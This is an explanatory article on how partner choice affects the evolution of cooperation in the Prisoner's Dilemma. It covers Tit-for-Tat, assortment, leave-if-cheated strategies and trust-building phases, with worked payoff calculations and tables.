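# Partner choice and the evolution of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

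## What is the Prisoner's Dilemma in a population, and what does partner choice change?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors both end up worse off than two cooperators. Biologists, economists and philosophers use the game to model exchanges in which the recipient gains more from help than the helper loses by giving it. In evolutionary versions, members of a large population play in pairs, and the more successful strategies become more common. Most of these versions pair players at random. Researchers who study partner choice give players some say in whom they play with, and examine whether cooperation then fares better or worse.

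According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve moderate sentences, and if both stay silent, both receive light ones. The entry also gives another story with the same structure. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, and each likes the other's colour better. Both would gain from a swap, but each would most like to end up with the two caps.

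### The payoffs

The game has four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

The simplest case is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c and gives the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Take b = 3 and c = 1, and add 1 to every payoff so that none is negative:

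| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = b − c + 1 = 3 | S = −c + 1 = 0 |
| Player defects | T = b + 1 = 4 | P = 0 + 1 = 1 |

Defecting saves the player exactly 1, the cost c, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the gain from defecting can depend on what the partner does. With the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against another defector. The rules below, which compare some quantity with c/b, hold exactly only for the donation game.

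### How payoffs change a population

In biological models, payoffs represent offspring, so players with higher payoffs leave more descendants, who use the same strategy as their parents. In social models, it makes more sense to think of people switching to a strategy with a higher payoff by copying others. When the population has only two strategies, it changes in the same direction under both interpretations, but at different speeds.

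The standard description is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of cooperators, V_C their average payoff, V_D the average payoff of defectors, and V the average over everyone. Then

dx/dt = x (V_C − V) = x (1 − x) (V_C − V_D).

Substituting V = x V_C + (1 − x) V_D into the first form gives the second. Cooperators therefore increase exactly when they earn more than defectors, and change is slow while either type is rare.

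When players are matched at random, cooperators and defectors alike meet a cooperator with probability x, the cooperators' share of the population. Cooperators therefore average 3x, and defectors average 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x. If 90% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2.7 and defectors earn 3.7. If 10% cooperates, they earn 0.3 and 1.3. Defectors always earn 1 more on average, so the cooperators' share falls whenever both types are present.

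Cooperators can decline quickly in a version with separate generations, where each strategy's next share equals its present share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff. If cooperators start at 90% of the population, they make up 87% after one generation, 51% after six and 4% after ten, while the average payoff drops from 2.8 to about 1.1. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every generation, but by the end they earn less than half of what cooperators earned at the start.

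### Repetition and Tit-for-Tat

The best-known way to avoid this result is to have the same two players meet repeatedly. In theory, this does not help if they know the number of rounds in advance, because both have reason to defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Models therefore usually give each pair a probability q of continuing for another round, so that no round is certain to be the last.

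Tit-for-Tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Two Tit-for-Tat players each earn 3 in every round, and since a partnership lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, each has an expected total of 3/(1 − q). A player who always defects gets 4 from a Tit-for-Tat partner in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + q/(1 − q). The defector does no better as long as q is at least 1/3. For any donation game, the condition is q ≥ c/b. At q = 0.5, Tit-for-Tat earns 6 and the defector earns 5, but at q = 0.2 the defector earns more, with 4.25 compared with 3.75.

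Tit-for-Tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs, had every program play every other, and found that Tit-for-Tat scored highest. It won again in the second tournament, against a larger field of entrants who knew the first results. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives, and it is easy to understand. Its reputation has since declined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it finished fourteenth of fifty in the closest replication of Axelrod's set-up, at an anniversary event in the 2000s. It also does badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. Over a long game, two error-prone Tit-for-Tat players average no more than two players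 who toss coins, which in the running example is 2 per round instead of the 3 they would earn without errors.

Tit-for-Tat is also hard to establish among defectors. A lone Tit-for-Tat player loses 1 in the first round of each partnership and never recovers it, whatever the value of q. A few Tit-for-Tat players can do better if they often meet each other. At q = 0.5 they out-earn the defectors once more than a fifth of their partnerships are with each other, and at q = 0.9 about one in twenty is enough.

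A population is neutrally stable if no rare newcomer earns more than the residents. More precisely, every possible newcomer must either earn less against a resident than residents earn against each other, or earn the same, in which case residents must earn at least as much against newcomers as newcomers earn against each other. A population of Tit-for-Tat players is neutrally stable when q is above c/b, and a population that always defects is neutrally stable for every q.

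A stricter standard than neutral stability would require every newcomer to do worse than the existing players, but no strategy in the repeated game can meet it, because some other strategy will always behave identically when only the two are present. Among Tit-for-Tat players, for example, someone who always cooperates behaves like everyone else and earns the same 3 per round. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show the limit of neutral stability. If unconditional cooperators replace Tit-for-Tat by chance, nobody is left to retaliate and defectors can spread.

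All of this depends on the models' assumption that chance both pairs players and separates them. A player who has just met a defector can defect in return but cannot leave. *Why humans might help strangers* calls this a "forced-play structure" and contrasts it with ordinary relationships, in which people pick their partners and drop unproductive ones. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between, since some partners, such as neighbours, are harder to replace than others, such as plumbers.

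### Who meets whom

Retaliation can make defection unprofitable. Even without retaliation, defection can be unprofitable if cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do.

Go back to players who always cooperate or always defect. A cooperator earns b times its chance of meeting a cooperator, minus c. A defector earns b times its own chance of meeting a cooperator. (The 1 added to every payoff cancels out.) Write r for the first chance minus the second. Cooperators then do better exactly when b × r is greater than c, or

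r > c/b.

This difference r is the assortment of the population. In the running example, r must exceed 1/3 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. Suppose half the population cooperates, cooperators meet cooperators 70% of the time, and defectors meet them 30% of the time. Then r is 0.4, and cooperators earn 2.1 while defectors earn 1.9. If those rates are 60% and 40% instead, r is 0.2, and cooperators earn 1.8 while defectors earn 2.2. Under random matching r is zero, which is why cooperators earned less than defectors at every value of x above.

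The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the biologist William Hamilton's condition for the evolution of help among kin. In that rule, r is relatedness, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines as the probability that a gene copy drawn from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient. Kinship is only one source of assortment, however. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) derived a version of the condition for groups that share a public good, by splitting each player's payoff into what it gets from its own act and what it gets from the acts of others in its group. When cooperating is a net loss to the cooperator, cooperation can spread only if cooperators receive more from the others in their groups, on average, than defectors do. This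 condition is the same whether or not those others are relatives. Because the argument is so general, it doesn't identify what produces the assortment, and Fletcher and Doebeli consider finding those mechanisms the real problem.

Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza had already separated two such mechanisms in 1982. One they called structural assortment: like meets like because of where the players are, for instance because offspring settle near their parents. The other, selective assortment, comes from active choice. A player looks at a sample of k potential partners, can tell how each of them plays, and picks one of its own type if the sample contains any. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, have since extended this model to more strategies, and their formulas make it easy to see what choice is worth. With the payoffs of the running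 example,

V_C = 3 − 3(1 − x)^k and V_D = 1 + 3x^k.

With k = 1 there is no choice, and the formulas give the random-matching payoffs. With k = 2 and half the population cooperating, cooperators earn 2.25 and defectors 1.75, so a choice between just two candidates reverses the result. Setting the two formulas equal shows that cooperators gain ground only while their share lies between about 21% and 79%. Below 21% they are too rare to find one another, and they die out. Above 79% even a defector's sample usually contains only cooperators, so defectors increase until the cooperators' share falls back to 79%. With k = 10 the range widens to roughly 4% to 96%. It never reaches 100%, because a single defector in a population of cooperators can only meet cooperators and earns 4 while they earn 3.

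This model assumes that defectors choose other defectors, which they have no reason to do. Suppose instead that everyone picks a cooperator whenever the sample has one. Both types then meet cooperators with the same probability, so r is zero and cooperators lose as they did under random matching, however large the sample. Partner choice therefore helps cooperation only if something keeps defectors from choosing just as well. The obvious candidate is that cooperators can turn defectors down or leave them.

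### Four kinds of partner choice

"Partner choice" covers several powers, and results about one need not carry over to another.

A player may be able to leave a partner after a round and be matched with someone new. The player only needs to know what the current partner did, and either partner can end the partnership. Leaving after a defection produces assortment in these models, without players having to recognise anyone in advance.

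A player who instead declines to play sits the round out and receives a fixed payoff, usually one between P and R. It matters how much the player loses by refusing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car buyer who refuses to deal with one seller can start negotiating with the next one straight away, but in the standard models of declining, a player who refuses has no chance of a good partner until the next pairing.

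Selecting a partner means comparing candidates before play, as in Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's model. The chooser must know something about the candidates, whether from memory, reputation or a visible sign, and in many settings the candidate must also consent.

The last power, rewiring, applies in networks, where each player has several neighbours at once. A player cuts the link to one neighbour and links to somebody else, keeping the other links. Partner choice then changes the structure of the population as well as what happens to a single pair.

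It is not obvious whether any of this helps cooperation. The clearest reason for doubt is that the option to leave, which lets a cooperator get away from a defector, also lets a defector escape the retaliation on which Tit-for-Tat depends, as Graser and colleagues point out.

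## How can leaving a bad partner make cooperation pay?

When cooperators leave defectors, they change who is in the matching pool, which consists of the players who currently have no partner. Cooperators who find each other stay together and so drop out of the pool, while defectors keep coming back to it. Leaving does a defector no direct harm, since it can cheat somebody else in the next round, but its next partner is often another defector.

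*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) uses a model to test whether this effect is enough by itself to support cooperation. Earlier studies had always combined leaving with something else that can support cooperation, such as retaliation. In the 2014 model, players can respond to a partner only by staying or leaving, and they know nothing about a new partner, who is drawn at random from the pool.

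### The model

A strategy has three parts: whether the player always cooperates or always defects, whether the player stays or leaves after the partner cooperates, and whether the player stays or leaves after the partner defects. Each part has two options, so there are eight strategies.

The leave-if-cheated strategy always cooperates, stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. One of the defecting strategies follows the same rule for staying and leaving. Its players, who can be called selective defectors, stay with any cooperator who doesn't leave them and leave other defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues prove that, whatever the mix of strategies in the pool, no cooperator does better than a leave-if-cheated player and no defector does better than a selective defector. Both spend as many rounds as they can with cooperators and as few as they can with defectors.

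Each round has five steps:

1. Players in the pool form new pairs at random. Everyone else keeps the partner from the round before.
2. Each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once.
3. Each player stays or leaves. If either partner leaves, the pair ends and both go to the pool.
4. Each player survives with probability δ, independently of everyone else. A player whose partner dies goes to the pool.
5. A newcomer replaces each player who died and starts in the pool.

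A newcomer usually copies someone who played in that round, with a probability proportional to that player's payoff. In the running example, a player who has just earned 4 is four times as likely to be copied as one who earned 1. With a small probability, the mutation rate, the newcomer instead picks one of the eight strategies at random. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo add in *LeLeLe (LEave and LEt LEave)*, the documentation of their simulation program, that newcomers can copy even a player who has just died. Payoffs affect how often a strategy is copied but not how long its users live, since everyone has the same expected lifetime of 1/(1 − δ) rounds.

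### Why leaving has to depend on what the partner did

If nobody ever leaves, each pair lasts until one partner dies. Cooperators and defectors draw partners from the same pool, and all pairs last equally long on average, so both types spend the same share of their rounds with cooperators. Assortment is therefore zero, and defectors earn 1 more per round than cooperators, as they do when players change partners at random.

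If everybody leaves after every round, players are matched at random each round, so assortment is again zero. Izquierdo and colleagues note that neither version can support any cooperation.

When players leave only defectors, cooperative partnerships last longer. Two leave-if-cheated players stay together until one dies, but a leave-if-cheated player paired with a defector leaves after one round. As a result, cooperators spend a larger share of their rounds with cooperators than defectors do, even though new pairs form at random.

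### When cooperators earn more

Consider a population of leave-if-cheated players and defectors who leave other defectors. Let α be the leave-if-cheated players' share of the pool, and assume it has stopped changing from round to round. Two leave-if-cheated players stay together for another round only if both survive, which has probability q = δ². Such a pair therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, while every other pair lasts one round.

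Follow a leave-if-cheated player through many partnerships. A share α of them are with other leave-if-cheated players, and these pay R per round for 1/(1 − q) rounds. The rest are with defectors and pay S for a single round. Dividing the total payoff by the total number of rounds gives the average per round:

V_C = [αR/(1 − q) + (1 − α)S] / [α/(1 − q) + (1 − α)].

A defector has a new partner every round, so its average is simpler:

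V_D = αT + (1 − α)P.

With the payoffs of the running example, these become

V_C = 3α / [α + (1 − α)(1 − q)] and V_D = 1 + 3α.

Setting them equal and rearranging gives a quadratic equation, 3qα² − 2qα + (1 − q) = 0, with the solutions

α = [1 ± √(1 − 3(1 − q)/q)] / 3.

Take an expected lifetime of 50 rounds, so that δ is 0.98, q is about 0.96 and a pair of leave-if-cheated players lasts about 25 rounds. The two solutions are then 0.02 and 0.65. Between them cooperators earn more than defectors, and outside them they earn less:

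| Leave-if-cheated share of the pool | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 2.75 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 2.99 | 3.70 |

At 1%, a leave-if-cheated player needs about a hundred tries to find another but lives for only 50 rounds on average, so most never do. Cooperators can spread only if their share exceeds the lower solution, 2%, and they die out below it.

When leave-if-cheated players make up 90% of the pool, cooperators already earn close to 3 and can hardly improve on that, while a defector moves from one cooperator to the next and earns 4 nine times out of ten. Defectors therefore multiply. As their share of the pool grows, each meets cooperators less often, and their advantage disappears when the leave-if-cheated share has fallen to 65%, the upper solution. If that share falls further, cooperators earn more than defectors and it rises again.

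The upper solution is thus a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, in which both earn about 2.94 per round. Izquierdo and colleagues prove that this mixture is neutrally stable against all eight strategies. Any population of only defectors is also neutrally stable, however long players live, because a lone cooperator earns 0 while the defectors earn 1.

### How long players must live

The square root in the solution exists only if q is at least 3/4. Since q is δ squared, the survival rate must be at least 0.866, which means an expected lifetime of about 7.5 rounds. If players die sooner, defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of α. For any donation game, the same calculation gives the minimum survival rate as

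δ = 2√(bc) / (b + c).

If the benefit is ten times the cost, a lifetime of between two and three rounds is enough, but if it is only one and a half times the cost, players must live for about 50 rounds.

Izquierdo and colleagues also give the condition for other Prisoner's Dilemmas:

δ = [√((R − S)(P − S)) + √((T − R)(T − P))] / (T − S).

With the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0.912, or about 11 rounds. A defector gains more from cheating a cooperator with these payoffs than in the running example, so cooperators need longer partnerships.

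In the running example, Tit-for-Tat holds off unconditional defectors once q reaches 1/3, whereas leaving requires q to reach 3/4. By the same calculation, leaving has the higher threshold in every donation game. A defector who has cheated a Tit-for-Tat player earns 1 in every later round of that partnership, but a defector whose partner has left gets a new partner from the pool, who may well be a cooperator. Leaving is therefore a milder punishment, and it works only if cooperative partnerships last long enough to be worth much more than a series of short ones.

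### Why the pool looks worse than the population

At a lifetime of 50, defectors make up 35% of the pool in the stable mixture but only about 3% of the population. In a population of 1,000, about 32 players are defectors, and all of them are in the pool at the start of every round because their partnerships never last longer than one round. Of the 968 cooperators, only about 58 are in the pool: newcomers, players whose partner has just died, and players who have just left a defector. The other 910 are with a partner they know to be a cooperator.

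Izquierdo and colleagues compare this with Gresham's law, the observation that worn banknotes circulate while people keep the crisp ones. The bad pool also keeps defectors in check. If defectors could draw partners from the whole population, they would meet a cooperator 97% of the time and earn about 3.9. Because they have to draw from the pool, they meet one only 65% of the time.

The rule that cooperators gain when assortment r exceeds c/b also applies here. In the stable mixture, cooperators spend 98% of their rounds with cooperators and defectors spend 65% of theirs with cooperators, a difference of one third, which equals c/b. At the lower solution, the shares are 35% for cooperators and 2% for defectors, which also differ by one third.

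This also lets us convert shares of the pool into shares of the population. Let p be the cooperators' share of the population. Everyone has one partner, so a randomly chosen player is paired with a cooperator with probability p. That probability is α for defectors and α + r for cooperators. Averaging over the two types gives p = α + pr, or p = α/(1 − r). When r is one third, p is 1.5 times α.

The share of pairs in which both partners cooperate follows from a similar balance. Each round a fraction q of these pairs survives, and the pool produces new ones in proportion to α². The two together keep the share constant when it equals α²/(1 − q(1 − α²)), which comes to about 95% at a lifetime of 50. For other lifetimes, the running example gives:

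| Expected lifetime (rounds) | Share of population cooperators must exceed | Share of population they settle at | Their share of the pool then | Pairs that cooperate mutually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36% | 64% | 43% | 49% |
| 20 | 9% | 91% | 61% | 86% |
| 50 | 3% | 97% | 65% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 66% | 97% |

Longer lives make cooperation easier to start and more complete once it is established, but they have little effect on the composition of the pool. In the stable mixture, cooperators never make up more than two thirds of the pool however long players live, even as defectors almost vanish from the population.

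### Why defectors survive

Defectors persist here for the same reason as in Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's model: a lone defector among cooperators always has a cooperator to cheat.

Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, studied nearly the same strategy without a pool. Partners who break up live alone from then on and receive a fixed payoff each round. Suppose the game's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and living alone yields 2.5. If players have a 0.75 chance of surviving each round, a defector who cheats a cooperator and then lives alone averages about 3.1 per round, slightly more than the 3 from lasting cooperation, and the population settles at 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors. If the chance of survival is 0.9, the defector's average falls to 2.75 and defectors die out. Long enough lives can therefore eliminate defectors if those who cheat never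 get another partner. When defectors can return to a pool, they can always find new victims, so longer lives make them rarer but don't eliminate them.

There is also some evidence of intermediate levels of cooperation among people. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reports an experiment in which players could end a partnership, and cooperation averaged 56% over 60 rounds. That average is consistent with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, but it could also arise if each person cooperated about half the time.

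### What the simulations add

The calculation so far assumes a very large population with very rare mutations. Izquierdo and colleagues also simulated 400 players with the payoffs of the running example and a mutation rate of 5%. For each lifetime, they ran the simulation once for each of the eight strategies, with all players starting with that strategy.

At a lifetime of 5 rounds, cooperation soon fell to almost nothing in every run, even runs that started with only cooperators. At a lifetime of 50, every run reached a high level of cooperation, even runs that started with only defectors. At a lifetime of 20, the population usually settled near one of these two states and sometimes switched between them.

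One run with a lifetime of 50 started with cooperators who never leave a partner. Selective defectors spread quickly at first, since each could keep a victim until one of them died. But the victims earned 0 and left few copies, and as they disappeared, the selective defectors ran out of partners to exploit. Leave-if-cheated players, who lose only one round to each defector they meet, then took over. The same sequence appears when all eight strategies start equally common, so an early rise in defection does not mean that cooperation will fail.

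It may seem odd that cooperation can emerge from a population of defectors when the calculation says that such a population is stable. The explanation lies in the mutation rate. If 5% of newcomers choose at random, there are always some leave-if-cheated players around, and at a lifetime of 50 cooperators need only about 3% of the population, or 13 players out of 400, to start gaining ground. To separate this from the luck of individual runs, Izquierdo and colleagues worked out equations for the average course of a very large population with mutation. They found two thresholds:

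| Mutation rate | Cooperation can last from a lifetime of | Cooperation takes over from every starting point from a lifetime of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 rounds | 38 rounds |
| 1% | 8 rounds | 182 rounds |
| 0.1% | 8 rounds | more than 1,000 rounds |

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on where the population starts. The first threshold barely changes with the mutation rate and is close to the calculated 7.5 rounds. The second rises steeply as mutations become rarer, because there are fewer newcomers to lift cooperators past the share they need. So the conclusion that a long life is enough for cooperation is much more secure for sustaining cooperation than for starting it among defectors. A mutation rate of 5% would be extremely high for genes, though it may be reasonable for people who copy each other carelessly or like to experiment.

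Mutation also reduces cooperation once it is established. At a lifetime of 20, the calculation predicts that 86% of pairs will cooperate mutually, but the average in the simulations' cooperative state was 68%. Half of all mutants are defectors, and another quarter are cooperators who never leave a defector, whom selective defectors can exploit. The equations that include mutation match the simulations closely, which suggests that mutation explains the gap, rather than the small population size.

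Izquierdo and colleagues ran a thousand simulations for each lifetime, up to round 10,000, and found the population in or near one of these two states more than 90% of the time. At the 5% mutation rate, the cooperative state's share of that time grew as the lifetime increased from 9 to 38 rounds. From 38 rounds on, the cooperative state accounted for nearly all of that time.

### Earlier versions of the strategy

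Several researchers had come up with the leave-if-cheated strategy before 2014, under different names. *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity* (Schuessler, 1989) calls it CONCO and pits it against other strategies in a large, anonymous society. Players could leave after each game, strategies had no memory, and nobody could trace a defector or learn of its reputation. Cooperation could still emerge, although many theorists had regarded memory or reputation as a precondition for it. *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation* (EdK-Group) later extended the result to a wider set of strategies, including some that stay with defectors and try to reform them.

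The name out-for-tat comes from Hayashi's *From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT* (1993), which describes a contest of computer programs in the style of Axelrod's tournaments. The programs formed a group, and two could play together only if they chose each other. Out-for-tat did well. Its first choice is its previous partner, unless that partner defected. Hayashi describes it as Tit-for-Tat applied to the choice of partners, since it shares the four properties that Axelrod credited for Tit-for-Tat's success. In 2004 Athena Aktipis gave the name Walk Away to a similar strategy, in a model where players move around in space.

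Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006) made the most direct comparison with Tit-for-Tat in *My Way or the Highway*, and named the strategy MOTH after the title. They modified Axelrod's tournament to let players leave their partners. Each match had a fixed number of games, and a player whose partnership ended continued with another partnerless player. After each match, the strategies' shares changed in proportion to their total scores. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

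As in the later model, the outcome depended most on how much time players had to benefit from a good partnership. When all eight strategies in the tournament started in equal numbers, those that open with defection did well in short matches and those that open with cooperation did well in long ones. The advantage shifted between four and ten games per match.

MOTH did slightly better than Tit-for-Tat when each separately faced unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. MOTH won a majority once matches lasted four games, while Tit-for-Tat needed five. In longer matches, MOTH averaged about 90% of players, compared with 85% for Tit-for-Tat. The difference was much larger when small numbers of both entered a population of six other strategies. With 10 or 20 games per match, MOTH players eventually outnumbered Tit-for-Tat players by about ten to one. A Tit-for-Tat player paired with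 an unconditional defector stays and earns 1 per game for the rest of the match, while a MOTH player leaves after one game and tries another partner.

Tit-for-Tat did better than MOTH in one respect, because together with unconditional cooperators it eliminated unconditional defectors in matches of more than 20 games. MOTH and unconditional cooperators never eliminated them, even in the longest matches. This fits the 2014 calculation, in which leaving cannot remove the last defectors because they keep finding new partners.

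Joyce and colleagues conclude that Tit-for-Tat succeeded largely because the tournament design did not let players leave their partners. Their simulations support this for the eight strategies they included, but that is a small number, and both MOTH and Tit-for-Tat failed in short matches. With five games per match, neither kept more than one or two players after entering the mixed population.

In 2010 Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo had already put the two responses to defection into a single evolutionary model. Their *Conditional Dissociation. Cyp+By* describes this kind of model, in which a strategy specifies a first move with a new partner and a response (cooperate, defect or leave) to each of the partner's two possible moves, giving 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies. Tit-for-Tat and leave-if-cheated differ only in their response to defection, since Tit-for-Tat defects in return and leave-if-cheated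 leaves.

The 2010 population also ended up in either a defecting or a partly cooperative state, depending mainly on how long players lived. In the cooperative state, leave-if-cheated players coexisted with defectors, and Tit-for-Tat survived only in small numbers. The payoffs in the running example may explain why. Once cooperation is common, a player with a lifetime of 50 who has just left a defector is in the same position as a newcomer and can expect about 2.94 per round for the rest of its life, whereas a Tit-for-Tat player who stays and trades defections with the same partner gets 1.

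The 18 strategies leave out many others, such as defecting at first and then cooperating only with a partner who stays. Izquierdo and colleagues show that players who do this can invade the 2014 mixture. But when Graser and colleagues simulated richer strategies, they still found substantially more cooperation with the option to leave than without it.

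## What stops a defector from cheating and moving on?

Tit-for-Tat punishes a defector in the next round, but by then the defector may have left. Lee Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson (1991) described Rover, a strategy that defects and moves between patches of cooperators, and Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar (1993) studied a similar "free rider" among mobile animals. Brembs (1996) reviewed both models in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*. The outcome in each model depends on how long a defector takes to find its next victim.

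Let τ be the average search time and Θ the average length of a cooperative partnership, both in rounds. For this calculation, take the extra 1 off every payoff in the running example, so that T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and let a round of searching also pay 0. Tit-for-Tat players earn R for Θ rounds and then search for τ rounds, so they average ΘR/(Θ + τ). A free rider among them earns T in one round and then searches, for an average of T/(1 + τ). In a donation game, Tit-for-Tat players therefore do better when

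Θ > τT / (τR + S),

which is Enquist and Leimar's condition. If τ is no greater than −S/R, half a round in this example, free riders do better however long partnerships last. If a search takes one round, partnerships must last more than three rounds. If it takes two, they must last more than two, and for very long searches the minimum approaches T/R, or 1.5.

Dugatkin and Wilson found two thresholds for travel time. Above the upper one, Rover cannot invade a population of Tit-for-Tat players, and below the lower one it takes over. Between the thresholds, the two strategies coexist. Brembs suggests that cooperators could make moving harder through hostility to strangers or initiation rites. They could also split their cooperation into many small exchanges, so that a single defection gains little.

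Ferrière and Michod (1996), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations*, object that both models let only the defectors move. In their model, Tit-for-Tat players and defectors both wander along a line and play with their neighbours. A small cluster of Tit-for-Tat players can spread only if the surrounding defectors are mobile enough and the Tit-for-Tat players are about as mobile or somewhat more so. Mobility can therefore help cooperation. But these players move at random, whatever their partners do, so the model does not cover defectors who leave on purpose after cheating.

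### Why immediate cooperation cannot last

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether cooperation can survive even when a matching pool supplies a new partner every round, so that players who leave spend no time searching. Players die, leave and find new partners as in the 2014 model of Izquierdo and colleagues, but they have many more possible strategies because their choices to cooperate, defect, stay or leave can depend on everything that has happened in the current partnership.

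Their first result is that no Nash equilibrium has everyone cooperating in the first round of each partnership. A population is in Nash equilibrium if no player could earn more by changing strategy while everyone else kept theirs.

Suppose everyone cooperates in the first round with a new partner, whatever they do later. A player who defects and leaves then meets a new cooperator every round and earns T each time (4 in the running example). The others play only with each other and cannot average more than R (3). So a player does better by switching to defecting and leaving, and the population is not in equilibrium.

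The argument holds however long players live and however harshly they retaliate, because the cheat leaves before the second round. It rules out Tit-for-Tat as an equilibrium, though Tit-for-Tat is one when players cannot leave and partnerships last long enough. It does not rule out the 2014 mixture of leave-if-cheated players and defectors, because some of those players defect in the first round.

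A population in which everyone defects and leaves is a Nash equilibrium, but Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that it is not neutrally stable. Suppose a few newcomers defect in the first round, stay if the partner also defected, and cooperate from the second round on. A newcomer paired with a resident earns 1, as residents do, and the resident then leaves. Two newcomers who meet each earn 1 in the first round and 3 in every later round. The newcomers therefore do better than the residents even when very rare, whereas leave-if-cheated players need a minimum share of the pool to do so.

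Defectors who stay with other defectors are harder to displace, because a newcomer paired with one of them cooperates in the second round and earns 0. Finding out how often an evolving population overcomes this obstacle requires simulations.

### The trust-building phase

These newcomers use the simplest version of a strategy that makes cheating unprofitable. In the general version, a trust-building player defects for the first k rounds of a partnership, called the trust-building phase, and stays only if the partner also defects. Graser and colleagues explain that although both players defect during this phase, staying together builds trust in anticipation of later cooperation. After the first k rounds, the player cooperates, and leaves if the partner defects.

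Suppose everyone follows this strategy and one player's partnership has reached the cooperative stage. If that player defects, they gain T − R, but their partner leaves. They must then play k rounds of mutual defection with someone new, earning P in each instead of R.

The player might have lost the partner anyway, however. The old partnership would have lasted another round with probability q, another two rounds with probability q², and so on. If it would have ended by then, cheating makes no difference, because the player would have had to start again in any case. The expected loss is therefore (R − P)(q + q² + … + q^k), and cheating does not pay when

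(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ q + q² + … + q^k.

In the running example the left side is 1/2, so one round of mutual defection is just enough at q = 0.5. At q = 0.4, one round gives only 0.4, but two give 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56, which is enough. At q = 0.3, the sum never exceeds 0.43 however many rounds are added, so no trust-building phase is long enough.

| Pair continuation probability q | Expected lifetime (rounds) | Opening rounds of defection needed | Average payoff per round |
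|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50 | 1 | 2.92 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.32 |
| 0.35 | 2.4 | 3 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | no number suffices | 1.00 |

The average payoff in the table is P + q^k(R − P), since a share q^k of all rounds falls in the cooperative stage. Near the bottom of the table, most partnerships end before anyone cooperates, so cooperation is possible in principle but raises the average payoff very little.

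If q exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), a long enough trust-building phase can stop defectors from gaining by cheating and moving on. In a donation game this threshold is c/b, the same minimum that Tit-for-Tat needs when players cannot leave. The option to leave means the population must give up cooperation in the opening rounds, but cooperation remains possible at every value of q where it was possible without that option, except the exact minimum. In the running example, the 2014 mixture needs q to be at least 3/4. Trust-building works with much shorter lives because nobody exploits the cooperators.

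A defector could sit through the opening round, defect in the second and leave. At a lifetime of 50, this strategy earns about 2.5 per round, compared with 2.92 for staying and cooperating. Without the opening round, the same player would earn 4.

Any opening phase long enough to deter defectors is an equilibrium, so a population may end up waiting much longer than necessary. A population whose phase is only just long enough can sometimes be invaded. At exactly q = 0.5, players who wait two rounds can invade a population that waits one, even though the one-round population is in Nash equilibrium. At any higher q, the one-round population is neutrally stable.

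### Early and late cooperators

Having everyone wait is wasteful. Under some payoffs, a population can do better when only some members wait, and the risk of meeting one of them deters cheating.

In a mix of two types, early cooperators play the leave-if-cheated strategy, and late cooperators play the trust-building strategy with one opening round of defection. Partners of the same type stay together until one dies. When an early cooperator meets a late one, the early one earns S, the late one earns T, and they separate after one round.

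Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara illustrate this with payoffs T = 60, R = 55, P = 0 and S = −1, and a survival rate of 0.95. Cheating a cooperator gains only 5 here, while mutual defection costs 55 compared with mutual cooperation. With these numbers q is about 0.90, and two players of the same type stay together for about ten rounds on average. If α is the early cooperators' share of the matching pool, the two types average

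V_early = [55α/(1 − q) − (1 − α)] / [α/(1 − q) + (1 − α)]

V_late = [60α + 55(1 − α)q/(1 − q)] / [α + (1 − α)/(1 − q)].

As in the 2014 model, each formula divides the expected payoff from a partnership by its expected length.

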